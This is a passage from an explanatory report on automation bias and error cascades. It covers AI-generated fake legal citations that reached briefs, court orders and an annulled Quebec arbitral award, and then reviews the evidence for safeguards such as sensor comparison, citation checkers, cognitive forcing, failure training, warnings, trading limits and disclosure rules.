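The Oregon judge called the deletion in *Couvrette* a coverup. Deleting a fake case can make a brief more misleading if the claim that depended on it stays in. A reader who looks up a fake citation can discover that the claim has no support, but once the citation is gone, the claim may pass for a settled rule.

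The *Couvrette* total combines two orders, and such totals can include the other side's legal fees. Bloomberg Government reports that the same Oregon court fined a lawyer $15,500 that December, apparently in this case, for citing fake cases and not being candid or apologetic enough. If the fine was part of this case, most of the total was probably fees. According to the article, the largest awards arise because opponents now ask for compensation for the time they spend contesting false citations. A lawyer who keeps defending a false citation adds to that time.

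In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that more openness would probably or possibly have led to lighter penalties. The Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose its source. Disclosing the source lets the reader know what else to distrust. If Lacey's lawyers had told Wilner that two citations came from an AI-assisted outline, he would have known to doubt everything else from that outline.

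Lawyers have kept making the problem worse even after these widely reported cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes how a federal court asked Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, for copies of four cases that it could not find. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases with different details, and she did not admit using AI until the judge asked. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November 2026 for this and for neglecting other clients.

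Over-trust explains how these citations got into the briefs but not why lawyers defended them. Once an opponent or a judge says a case can't be found, the lawyer has a strong reason to doubt the machine. Lawyers who still defend the citation seem to act more from embarrassment or fear of punishment, and sometimes to deceive deliberately, as with the known faults in Horizon.

The response was more candid in *United States v. Cohen*, a 2024 case that Wilner's order cites. A defence lawyer volunteered that she had been unable to verify citations in a colleague's brief. The colleague said he would have withdrawn them immediately if given the chance, and the court did not find bad faith.

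## How did invented citations end up in court orders?

Invented citations have ended up in court orders because judges issued orders that other people had drafted, and nobody looked up the cited cases. In two Georgia cases, the winning side's lawyer wrote, or apparently wrote, the draft. In a federal case in Mississippi, the judge's own staff wrote it. A false citation does more damage in an order than in a brief, which only asks the court for a decision.

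### Orders that lawyers write

American trial judges often ask a lawyer, usually on the winning side, to draft the order. The judge can edit this proposed order, reject it or sign it unchanged, and the signature makes it the court's own ruling. The practice saves time, and a lawyer who has just argued the case knows it well. But that lawyer wants the ruling to survive an appeal, which is a reason to pack it with supporting cases.

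The main safeguard is the opposing lawyer, who has the most to gain from showing that a cited case is invented. This safeguard worked in *Mata*, where Avianca's lawyers soon reported the problem. It works only if the opponent has the time and money to look up every case, and does so before the judge rules.

### Payne v. State

In December 2023 a Georgia court convicted Hannah Payne of murdering Kenneth Herring, whom she had confronted after a road collision. She is serving life plus 13 years. The court denied her request for a new trial, and she appealed, arguing that her trial lawyer should have raised other defences.

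The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, decided on 5 May 2026, shows how far the false citations spread. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney who represented the state throughout, used AI to draft several of the documents. Some of the cases she cited did not exist, and others did not support the points she cited them for.

| Document | Date | Bad citations |
|---|---|---|
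| State's briefs against a new trial | 2025 | At least 22 |
| State's proposed order | 2025 | No published count |
| Order refusing a new trial | 12 September 2025 | Nine at first, later at least 11 |
| State's appeal brief | 16 December 2025 | Nine that Leslie withdrew |

Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* compared Leslie's 37-page draft with the 33-page order that Judge Jewel Scott issued and found the same number of citations in both. Somebody had evidently shortened the text without looking up the cases.

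Payne's appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, missed the fake citations too. He apologised to the justices and said he sometimes does not read all the cases his opponents cite. His client was serving a life sentence, and finding even one fake case in the order would have given Fleischman a strong argument. If the opposing side did not check the citations in a murder appeal, courts can hardly rely on it to do so in a dispute over a few thousand dollars.

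Chief Justice Nels Peterson raised the false citations at oral argument in March 2026. Leslie answered that somebody had revised the order she prepared, and that she did not believe her version had contained them. Peterson pointed out that the nonexistent cases were also in her earlier brief. On 27 March she admitted that AI had generated the citations and that she had not verified them.

Leslie clearly relied too much on the AI, since she had months to look up the cases. It is less clear whether Judge Scott did, because she was relying on a prosecutor, may not have known that AI was involved, and was following a common practice.

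The Supreme Court cancelled the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written. It also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required 12 extra hours of legal education, and admonished her and her office. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026) reports that the district attorney, Tasha Mosley, had already suspended Leslie from her role and filed a complaint with the State Bar.

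Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, dissented in part, objecting to what she took to be a reprimand of Mosley herself. She wrote that a district attorney must be able to trust her staff, and that Mosley had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not Mosley personally. It had good reason to hold the office responsible. LaGrua is right that no district attorney can read every case in every brief, but an office can decide who checks citations before filing, and Mosley wrote in her letter that she was only then expanding the office's policies to address AI.

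### A warning ten weeks earlier

About ten weeks before Judge Scott signed the *Payne* order, the Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with a very similar order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case. Sufyan Esaam had notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by publishing a legal notice. She had moved to Texas, and she later asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. The order listed Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, as its preparer, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

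This time the opposing side did check the citations, but only after the ruling. Shahid told the appeal court that both cases were fictitious. Lynch did not address this in the reply brief and cited 15 more cases, 11 of which were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request for legal fees. The court fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed, cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

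AI use is only suspected in *Shahid*. The judges wrote that they could "only speculate" about it and made no finding about who put the fictitious cases into the order.

Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, and an appellant has little evidence to prove otherwise without a transcript of the hearing. Shahid had not supplied one, and Esaam's side argued that the court therefore could not review the trial judge's factual findings. The appeal judges held that the two fictitious cases were enough to overcome the presumption. If Shahid had not noticed them, the court might well have presumed that the ruling was sound.

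Eleven days after *Shahid*, a judge in Atlanta issued the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. It applied only to his own cases, so it did not apply to Payne's case in neighbouring Clayton County.

### A draft from the judge's own staff

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the false material came from the court itself. Teachers, students and others sued in June 2025 over House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Henry Wingate, a federal judge, blocked the law with a temporary order on 20 July 2025 and later with a preliminary injunction, meant to last while the case continued. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region,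 cancelled the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over the case.

Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, sets out what the appeal judges found in the temporary order:

- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles.
- It attributed four phrases to the law that the law does not contain, including "critical race theory".
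- It cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.
- It stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

Anyone involved in the case could spot a false plaintiff more easily than a false precedent, and the state's lawyers reported errors within two days. Wingate's court replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date. It called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to restore the first version to the public record. The appeal judges had the first version because the state had attached a copy to a later filing, and they wrote that they were lucky to have it at all.

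As in *Lacey*, correcting some errors left others in place. The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to another federal appeal court. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that it came up again at the appeal hearing.

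The appeal court established what the orders contained, but it relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors got there. In October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked about AI, Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that the draft had reached the public record by mistake, without his chambers' usual review. This could explain the first version, but not why *Cousins* appeared in the second. The state had already complained about errors by then, so somebody should have looked up every case before the court issued the second version.

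Judge Jerry Smith's opinion accused the district court of more than carelessness. He wrote that the court, or "being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Smith was inferring a motive, and only one of the other two judges joined this criticism. The third, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the final paragraph, which cancels the injunction and reassigns the case, a remedy the Fifth Circuit rarely uses. The appeals court imposed no penalty on Wingate.

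### When both sides cite false cases

Opposing lawyers are a poor safeguard against invented citations if they are making the same mistake. Tom Withers, a lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over unpaid legal fees. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* reports that the lawyers on both sides were all involved in filings that cited nonexistent cases.

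Federal judge Sharion Aycock raised the matter herself in December 2025, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*. The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026) reports that two of the lawyers admitted at a January hearing that they had not verified their filings. On 8 June Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and cancelled the trial. She fined each of them $1,000 to $3,500 and barred two from her court for two years.

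Aycock found that both sides had used AI. Lawyers who do not look up their own cases are unlikely to look up their opponents', so the same careless habit can remove both checks. This is a common-cause failure even if the two sides used different AI tools. A lawyer who knows their own brief is unchecked may also hesitate to draw attention to their opponent's.

### The annulled Quebec award

Arbitration has fewer checks than a court case. The parties choose a private decision-maker, an arbitrator, and normally cannot appeal the decision, called an award. A judge can annul an award only on a few grounds, which do not include mistakes about the law.

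The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care centre claiming about $1.2 million from a public health authority. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the centre had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. He supported his reasoning with one article and four earlier decisions, but none of the five existed. Three of the references led to unrelated court decisions.

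Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026. He reasoned that the parties had chosen Jeanniot and were entitled to his own decision. Because every authority was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his decision to AI, which broke the agreed procedure.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind and treats the use of AI as a fact. The court, however, inferred AI use from the false references, on the balance of probabilities, and its judgment mentions no admission or expert evidence.

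AI very likely supplied the references, because a person is unlikely to invent five by accident. The evidence that AI made the decision is weaker, because an arbitrator could make up his own mind and then ask a chatbot for cases that supported him, as Schwartz did for his argument in *Mata*. Sheehan replied that writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. He also accepted that an award could stand if the AI use was minor or the false references did not matter much.

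### Do false authorities spread?

A false case in a published ruling could mislead lawyers who find it there, especially if a legal database treats it as real. Legal databases briefly did so after *Mata*, in which Judge Castel had attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his order as an example, marked with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both Westlaw and Lexis at first copied in the decision's full text and added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had removed the text, added warnings and replaced the decision with an image, so readers could still see it but could not follow its citations.

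The two databases now put a notice above rulings that discuss false citations:

| | Westlaw | Lexis |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The citations are unverified, probably came from AI that a party or lawyer used, and are not the court's | The citations cannot be verified and may be invalid |
| Links from false citations | Unavailable | New system meant to block them |
| Rulings marked by 5 June 2026 | 797 | 889 |

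Both databases have sometimes linked a fake case to the real case on the same page of the law reports. Lexis also plans to tell readers what is wrong with each citation, such as a false quotation from a real case.

Westlaw's wording suits a ruling in which a judge punishes a lawyer for false citations. It would be wrong for the orders in *Payne* and *Fitch*, where the court itself had relied on the false material. Neither company's notice can help with an error that nobody has found. If the losing side appealed one in ten of the orders that contain false citations, and the appeal court noticed the problem in half of those appeals, 95% of these orders would still carry no warning.

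UNC Law Library found that only one other court had cited *Varghese* by June 2026. The Fifth Circuit cited it in *Fletcher* to illustrate the danger. This is reassuring, but *Varghese* is probably the best-known fake case in the world, and a less famous one could spread more easily. In *Payne* and *Shahid*, false cases moved from a lawyer's filing into a ruling, but none of these sources describes one that then moved into another court's reasoning. One reason may be that trial court orders do not bind other courts, so lawyers seldom cite them.

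### Delay or a wrong result?

The false citations delayed both cases. In *Payne*, nearly eight months passed between the order and its cancellation, and the trial court then had to start on a new one. The Quebec award stood for more than eight months before the parties had to choose another arbitrator. Any appeal would have taken some of this time, but the repeated work would not have been necessary. The Georgia justices complained that the false citations had distracted them from deciding Payne's appeal.

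It is much harder to show that anybody got the wrong result, because a ruling can cite false cases and still be correct if real ones support it. In the Quebec dispute, Sheehan noted that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar requirement, a 120-day notice period in a building contract, and Jeanniot could have cited that decision. But even the health authority acknowledged that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue. Sheehan thought the breach had probably affected the outcome, since reading real decisions might have changed Jeanniot's mind. The new arbitrator may still dismiss the claim.

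In *Payne*, Leslie told the justices that valid precedents and the trial record also supported the state's position, according to Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* (2026). She had an obvious interest in saying so. The justices did not rule on that claim, and Payne remains convicted.

The effect is most immediate in Mississippi. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeal judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate, which would be hard to prove. But the majority also held that he had misread real Supreme Court decisions, so the injunction might have been lifted anyway. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case proceeds, although no appeal court has decided whether it is constitutional. The teachers and students who sued have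 lost their protection for now, though they supplied none of the false material.

The repeated decisions will partly test whether the false authorities changed the outcomes. If the Georgia courts and the new Quebec arbitrator reach the same results using real authorities, the false ones will have wasted the parties' time and money without changing who won. A different result would be harder to interpret, because a new arbitrator or a judge who has just been overruled might decide differently for other reasons.

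## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

In experiments, several safeguards have made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but none has prevented it entirely. Other safeguards are supported by field data, or by sound arguments that have yet to be tested.

| Link in the cascade | Safeguard | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Initial error | Comparing sensors | Engineering tests and flight records |
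| Initial error | Software that checks citations | Plausible reform |
| Acceptance | Answering first, or forced reflection | Experiments with mixed results |
| Acceptance | Practice with automation failures | Small experiments |
| Acceptance | Personal accountability | Experiments with mixed results |
| Acceptance | Warnings | Experiments with mixed results |
| Transfer | Limits on orders before they reach the market | Individual incidents |
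| Transfer | Trading halts | Field data, open to dispute |
| Transfer | Courts writing their own orders | Plausible reform |
| Recovery | Manual-flying practice | A correlation in a simulator |
| Recovery | Prompt disclosure | Individual court cases |
| Recovery | Incident reporting | Field data on hazards, not on accidents prevented |

### Comparing sensors

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that one bad sensor could no longer push the nose down again and again. The FAA (2022) describes the main changes:

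- MCAS does not act on a sensor's reading if it differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- MCAS stops if the tail moves so far that pilots could no longer control the aircraft with the control column alone.
- The flight-control computers check each other's commands to the tail and shut down wrong ones.

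The Lion Air sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees and the Ethiopian one by much more, so comparing each plane's two sensors would have caught both errors. Boeing and the FAA tested the new software in simulators and in flight. The FAA also dropped the original design's assumption that the crew would react quickly enough, and wanted a safe landing not to depend on it.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. MCAS switches off if the sensors disagree, but the pilots still have to work out which instruments to believe. The comparison also misses errors smaller than 5.5 degrees, and larger ones that affect both sensors equally. A repair workshop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor without noticing, and a workshop could make the same mistake on both sensors in a pair. The manufacturer's repair manual now requires a final independent check for this reason.

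A third sensor does not solve the problem if two fail together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar values during the climb from Bilbao. The flight computers relied on the two that agreed and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control by switching off some of the air-data units.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors in the aircraft's next upgrade that compare each angle-of-attack sensor with how it should behave. One checks for the brief swing to a high value that a working sensor shows at liftoff. If a sensor fails such a test, the software blocks or replaces its data and tells the pilots which side has failed. Pilots also get a switch to silence a false stick shaker. In principle, these monitors could catch two sensors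 that fail in the same way. Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* reports that the European regulator required the system as a third source of data when it let the MAX fly again.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for past sensor failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. This is encouraging field data, but it comes from the manufacturer and covers only kinds of failure that have already happened. Boeing also gives no figure for how often the monitors would reject a good sensor.

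Most of the fleet will wait years for the upgrade. It will arrive first on the 737-10, a new model whose planned test flights ended in July 2026, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that US law gives airlines three years from that model's certification to fit the system to MAX aircraft already in service.

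### Checking citations by computer

A citation checker looks up each reference in a legal database. It should be good at catching invented cases, because the database does not depend on the LLM that wrote the citation. UNC Law Library says these checkers can help, and so can finding and reading the case. The checker has to match the parties' names as well as the page number, because legal databases have linked fake cases to real ones on the cited page.

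Checking only that cases exist would miss many errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false, although most of the cited cases were real. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) reports that the lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his drafts, ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors, and filed the result without reading it.

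Software that searched the decisions for the quoted words would have done better, but it would still accept a genuine quotation that did not support the argument. A lawyer who sees a green tick beside every case may also over-trust the checker and stop reading the cases. Researchers could test whether checkers help overall by planting different kinds of error in briefs and counting how many get past lawyers with and without the software.

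### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to keep people from quickly accepting an AI's answer. For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants, recruited online, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations.

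Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer first and then reconsider, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
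| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance but did not noticeably improve overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people without AI. When the AI was right, judging by the averages, participants answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. Some people therefore seem to have rejected good advice, though the researchers did not test this difference.

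The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording one's own answer first over the other two. Doctors in the CORA study recorded theirs first and still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. However, recording an answer also lets an institution see later who changed their mind and whether they were right to.

Forced reflection also takes time. A 30-second wait per order would add 15 minutes a day for a doctor who signs 30 orders. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked less. A hospital that let staff choose the design might end up with the least protective one. The benefit also appeared larger among people who enjoy mental effort.

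The method may not work for harder professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. Institutions may therefore gain more by making checks easier than by forcing people to pause before difficult ones.

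### Practice with failures

Training can also teach people what an automation failure looks like. In the 2008 study *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure those students noticed.

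In the test that followed, the aid gave no alarm for two faults. Students who had only heard about failures missed the first fault 80% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had experienced failures. For the second fault, the rates were 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard about failures apparently learned the same lesson from experiencing one, but in a real plant that first failure might have caused an accident.

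The training did not help students catch a different kind of error. At the end, the aid correctly raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. The rate was almost the same in each group. Students who caught the false diagnosis had earlier checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had checked 49%. But a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

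In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students practised with wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. They then checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. Training should therefore include both missed alarms and wrong advice. These experiments were small, and the final analysis of the 2008 study included one group of 23 students. Students were tested soon after training, so the results do not show how long the benefit lasts. The cost is modest where simulators already exist, as in aviation, but a law firm would have to create its own exercises, for example by planting invented cases in practice briefs.

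*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but Bahner's result shows that suitable practice can greatly reduce one kind of error.

### Accountability and warnings

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias on a simulated flight task when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposed accountability made no significant difference among professional pilots. Pilots already know that their licence and their life depend on their performance, so having to answer to an experimenter may add little.

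Accountability seems most useful where people share a task and nobody can tell who did the checking. In Cymek's experiments, people who expected individual feedback on shared monitoring kept checking. Naming the person who will look up the citations in a brief takes little effort and fits this evidence better than a general reminder that everyone is responsible. But accountability could also make people reject good advice to protect themselves, and experiments that count only acceptance of bad advice would not detect this.

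Warnings are even easier to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled each picture and was always wrong about one type, which made up 10 of the 60 samples. Some students first read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

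| What students read | Errors on samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |

The wording seems to matter, although only the gap between 13% and 29% was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the task. The warning did not make students noticeably worse on other samples. But the task was so easy that they had little reason to reject a correct label, so this is weak evidence about whether warnings would make people less accurate in difficult cases.

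Students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its errors most, even though they later gave the best estimate of how often it had been wrong. Evidently, people can know a system's error rate without being alert to its errors.

In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, with 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI can be biased and wrong cut the error rate on the affected samples from about 30% to 17%. When they repeated this with 243 people, the warning barely helped while the AI was on. The error rate was 32% for people who read the warning and 35% for people who did not, compared with 4% for people working without AI. After the researchers switched the AI off, warned participants made fewer errors of the kind it had made than unwarned participants did (15% against 24%), so the warning did more to stop people from learning the AI's bias than from following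 its advice.

Vicente and Matute also cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model. Institutions should still use warnings because they are true and easy to give, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on them as the main protection.

### Stopping trades

A limit applied to orders before they reach the market can stop an error even if no one has noticed it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit could have done this within seconds if the firm had connected it to the order router.

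Such limits stopped only part of a mistaken order at Citigroup in May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the remaining $189 billion through to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up without reading all its warnings, much as UCSF's staff dismissed theirs, and that the bank had no control that would have rejected the whole order.

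The evidence for limits is a handful of incidents like this one, but the reasoning is strong because a computer can enforce a limit without detecting that anything is wrong. The drawbacks are that a hard limit sometimes blocks a legitimate trade and that the company has to set it. JPMorgan's managers showed how easily people can raise a limit or change the measure behind it.

Trading halts act on the whole market, after orders have begun to move prices. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the main stock-index contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return, although nobody knows what would have happened without it.

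US exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the index fell at least 7% on four days but never reached 13%.

The main objection to trading halts is that they can hasten the fall they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt soon has a reason to sell first, and each sale pushes prices closer to the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market crossed both thresholds within half an hour of opening. The authorities dropped the system that evening, after four trading days.

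China's thresholds were close together and its market often moved by several percent, so its experience is mainly evidence against that design. A review by US exchanges and other firms found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. But markets were also reacting to the virus and to emergency government measures, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the halts.

Halts on individual shares can create a different problem by making it hard for traders to value the funds that hold them. This happened on 24 August 2015, when US markets paused trading in single shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. The best-supported use of a halt is therefore a short pause that lets people check a price or a news report, such as the false tweet about the White House. A halt cannot correct a bad model that investors still trust when trading resumes.

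### Courts that write their own orders

When the Georgia Supreme Court sent *Payne* back, it told the trial court to issue an order that neither side's lawyers had written. This removes the easiest way for a lawyer's invented citation to end up in a ruling. It also takes up the judge's time, which could delay other cases in a busy court.

No comparison shows that judges who write their own orders cite fewer false cases. In *Fitch*, the judge's own staff produced the faulty draft, so the practice is not enough. A court could get much of the benefit by requiring someone other than the drafter to look up every citation before the judge signs. At a minute per citation, checking an order with 40 citations would take 40 minutes, far less time than an appeal and a new order.

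### Practice, disclosure and reporting

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash in San Francisco, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Ebbatson and colleagues had tested 66 professional pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator for *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (2010). Those who had recently flown more by hand generally controlled the aircraft better, especially its speed. Better pilots may choose to fly by hand more, so the study does not prove that practice caused the difference. Casner's experiment suggests that practice should include keeping track of the flight without computer help, because pilots lost more of that skill than of basic control.

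Prompt disclosure limits the damage from legal errors because a court cannot repeat a false case that a lawyer has already withdrawn. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, eight of the nine cases cited in the lawyers' motions did not exist. The lawyers promptly withdrew the motions and admitted using AI. The judge took into account the honesty of the lawyer who drafted them, but still fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Vaquill AI points out that penalties also depend on the number of false citations and on legal fees, so nobody can work out from such cases how much candour reduces a penalty. Some lawyers will stay silent if they expect nearly the same punishment whether or not they disclose an error.

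Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the FAA usually waives penalties for accidental rule breaches that people report within ten days. The reports have exposed many hazards, but they do not show how many accidents the system prevented.

Automatic records can capture some of the events that people don't report. The flight recorder on the aircraft that crashed near Amsterdam showed far more altimeter faults than pilots had reported, and Boeing used flight records rather than pilots' reports to test its new sensor monitors. Hospitals could count how often staff correct an AI summary before filing it. This would measure successful recoveries as well as failures, without anyone having to write a report.

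### Have sanctions and court rules reduced false citations?

Court records do not show that penalties have deterred lawyers from filing false citations. By Vaquill AI's count of Charlotin's database, American decisions about false citations that involved a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October. An Alabama court said in 2025 that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers, and in March 2026 the Sixth Circuit called smaller fines "plainly" inadequate. In Colorado, a court fined a lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell* for nearly 30 defective citations and fined him again ten months later for another false one.

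These figures do not show that sanctions have failed either. Far more lawyers now use AI, and opponents and judges have learned to look for its errors, so recorded cases could rise even as the error rate per AI-assisted brief falls. Worldwide quarterly totals fell during 2026, but for the reasons given earlier, this is weak evidence that sanctions work.

Fines alone might have little effect, because checking a brief can cost a lawyer more than the average penalty for not checking it. Suppose a full check takes two hours that the lawyer could bill at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains a false citation, and somebody catches a quarter of those, the chance of a penalty is 1 in 80. A $10,000 fine then costs an average of $125 per unchecked brief, much less than the $600 check. The fine would have to exceed $48,000 before checking became cheaper. Catching more errors, or making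 the check quicker with software, would have the same effect as raising the fine. Lawyers also fear suspension and public embarrassment, which may deter them more than the money.

Some courts have considered AI-specific rules. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-generated material for accuracy. Bloomberg Law reported that most lawyers who commented opposed the change, and some called it unnecessary because they already had to check their filings. The court dropped the proposal in 2024, but its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, told lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct.

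The Fifth Circuit (2026) explained its reasons in *Fletcher*. Lawyers already had a duty to give courts accurate information, and the judges had concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misuse of AI. But the brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements. This one brief does not prove that a certificate would have helped, since a lawyer who ignores the duty of accuracy may also sign a certificate without thinking.

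In May 2026, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) made everyone who signs a court filing vouch that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI, and it covers people representing themselves as well as lawyers. Courts can punish a false statement by striking the document, dismissing the case or awarding costs, but must first let the signer respond.

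The court also barred Florida's local courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, because these varied from court to court. The new rule is easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, since a judge can look up a case but often cannot tell who or what wrote a paragraph. But it doesn't provide the warning that disclosure would, and it relies on a promise. The lawyers in *Lacey* might well have signed that promise sincerely, because each firm assumed that somebody else had checked.

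The rule took effect on 15 June. To test whether it works, researchers could look up every citation in random samples of Florida filings from before and after that date, then compare the change in false citations with the change in a state without such a rule. Counting sanctions would be misleading, because a rule that makes sanctions easier to impose could increase them even as false citations fell.

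### What another reviewer adds

The earlier formula for the share of errors that get past every reviewer, b + (1 − b)mⁿ, can also be used to compare remedies. The example again has three reviewers (n = 3), who all defer to the same source 20% of the time (b = 0.2) and otherwise each miss one error in ten (m = 0.1).

| Change | Calculation | Errors that survive, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³ | 200.8 |
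| Add a fourth reviewer who defers with the others | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ | 200.1 |
| Halve each reviewer's misses when not deferring | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05³ | 200.1 |
| Cut deference by a quarter | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1³ | 150.9 |
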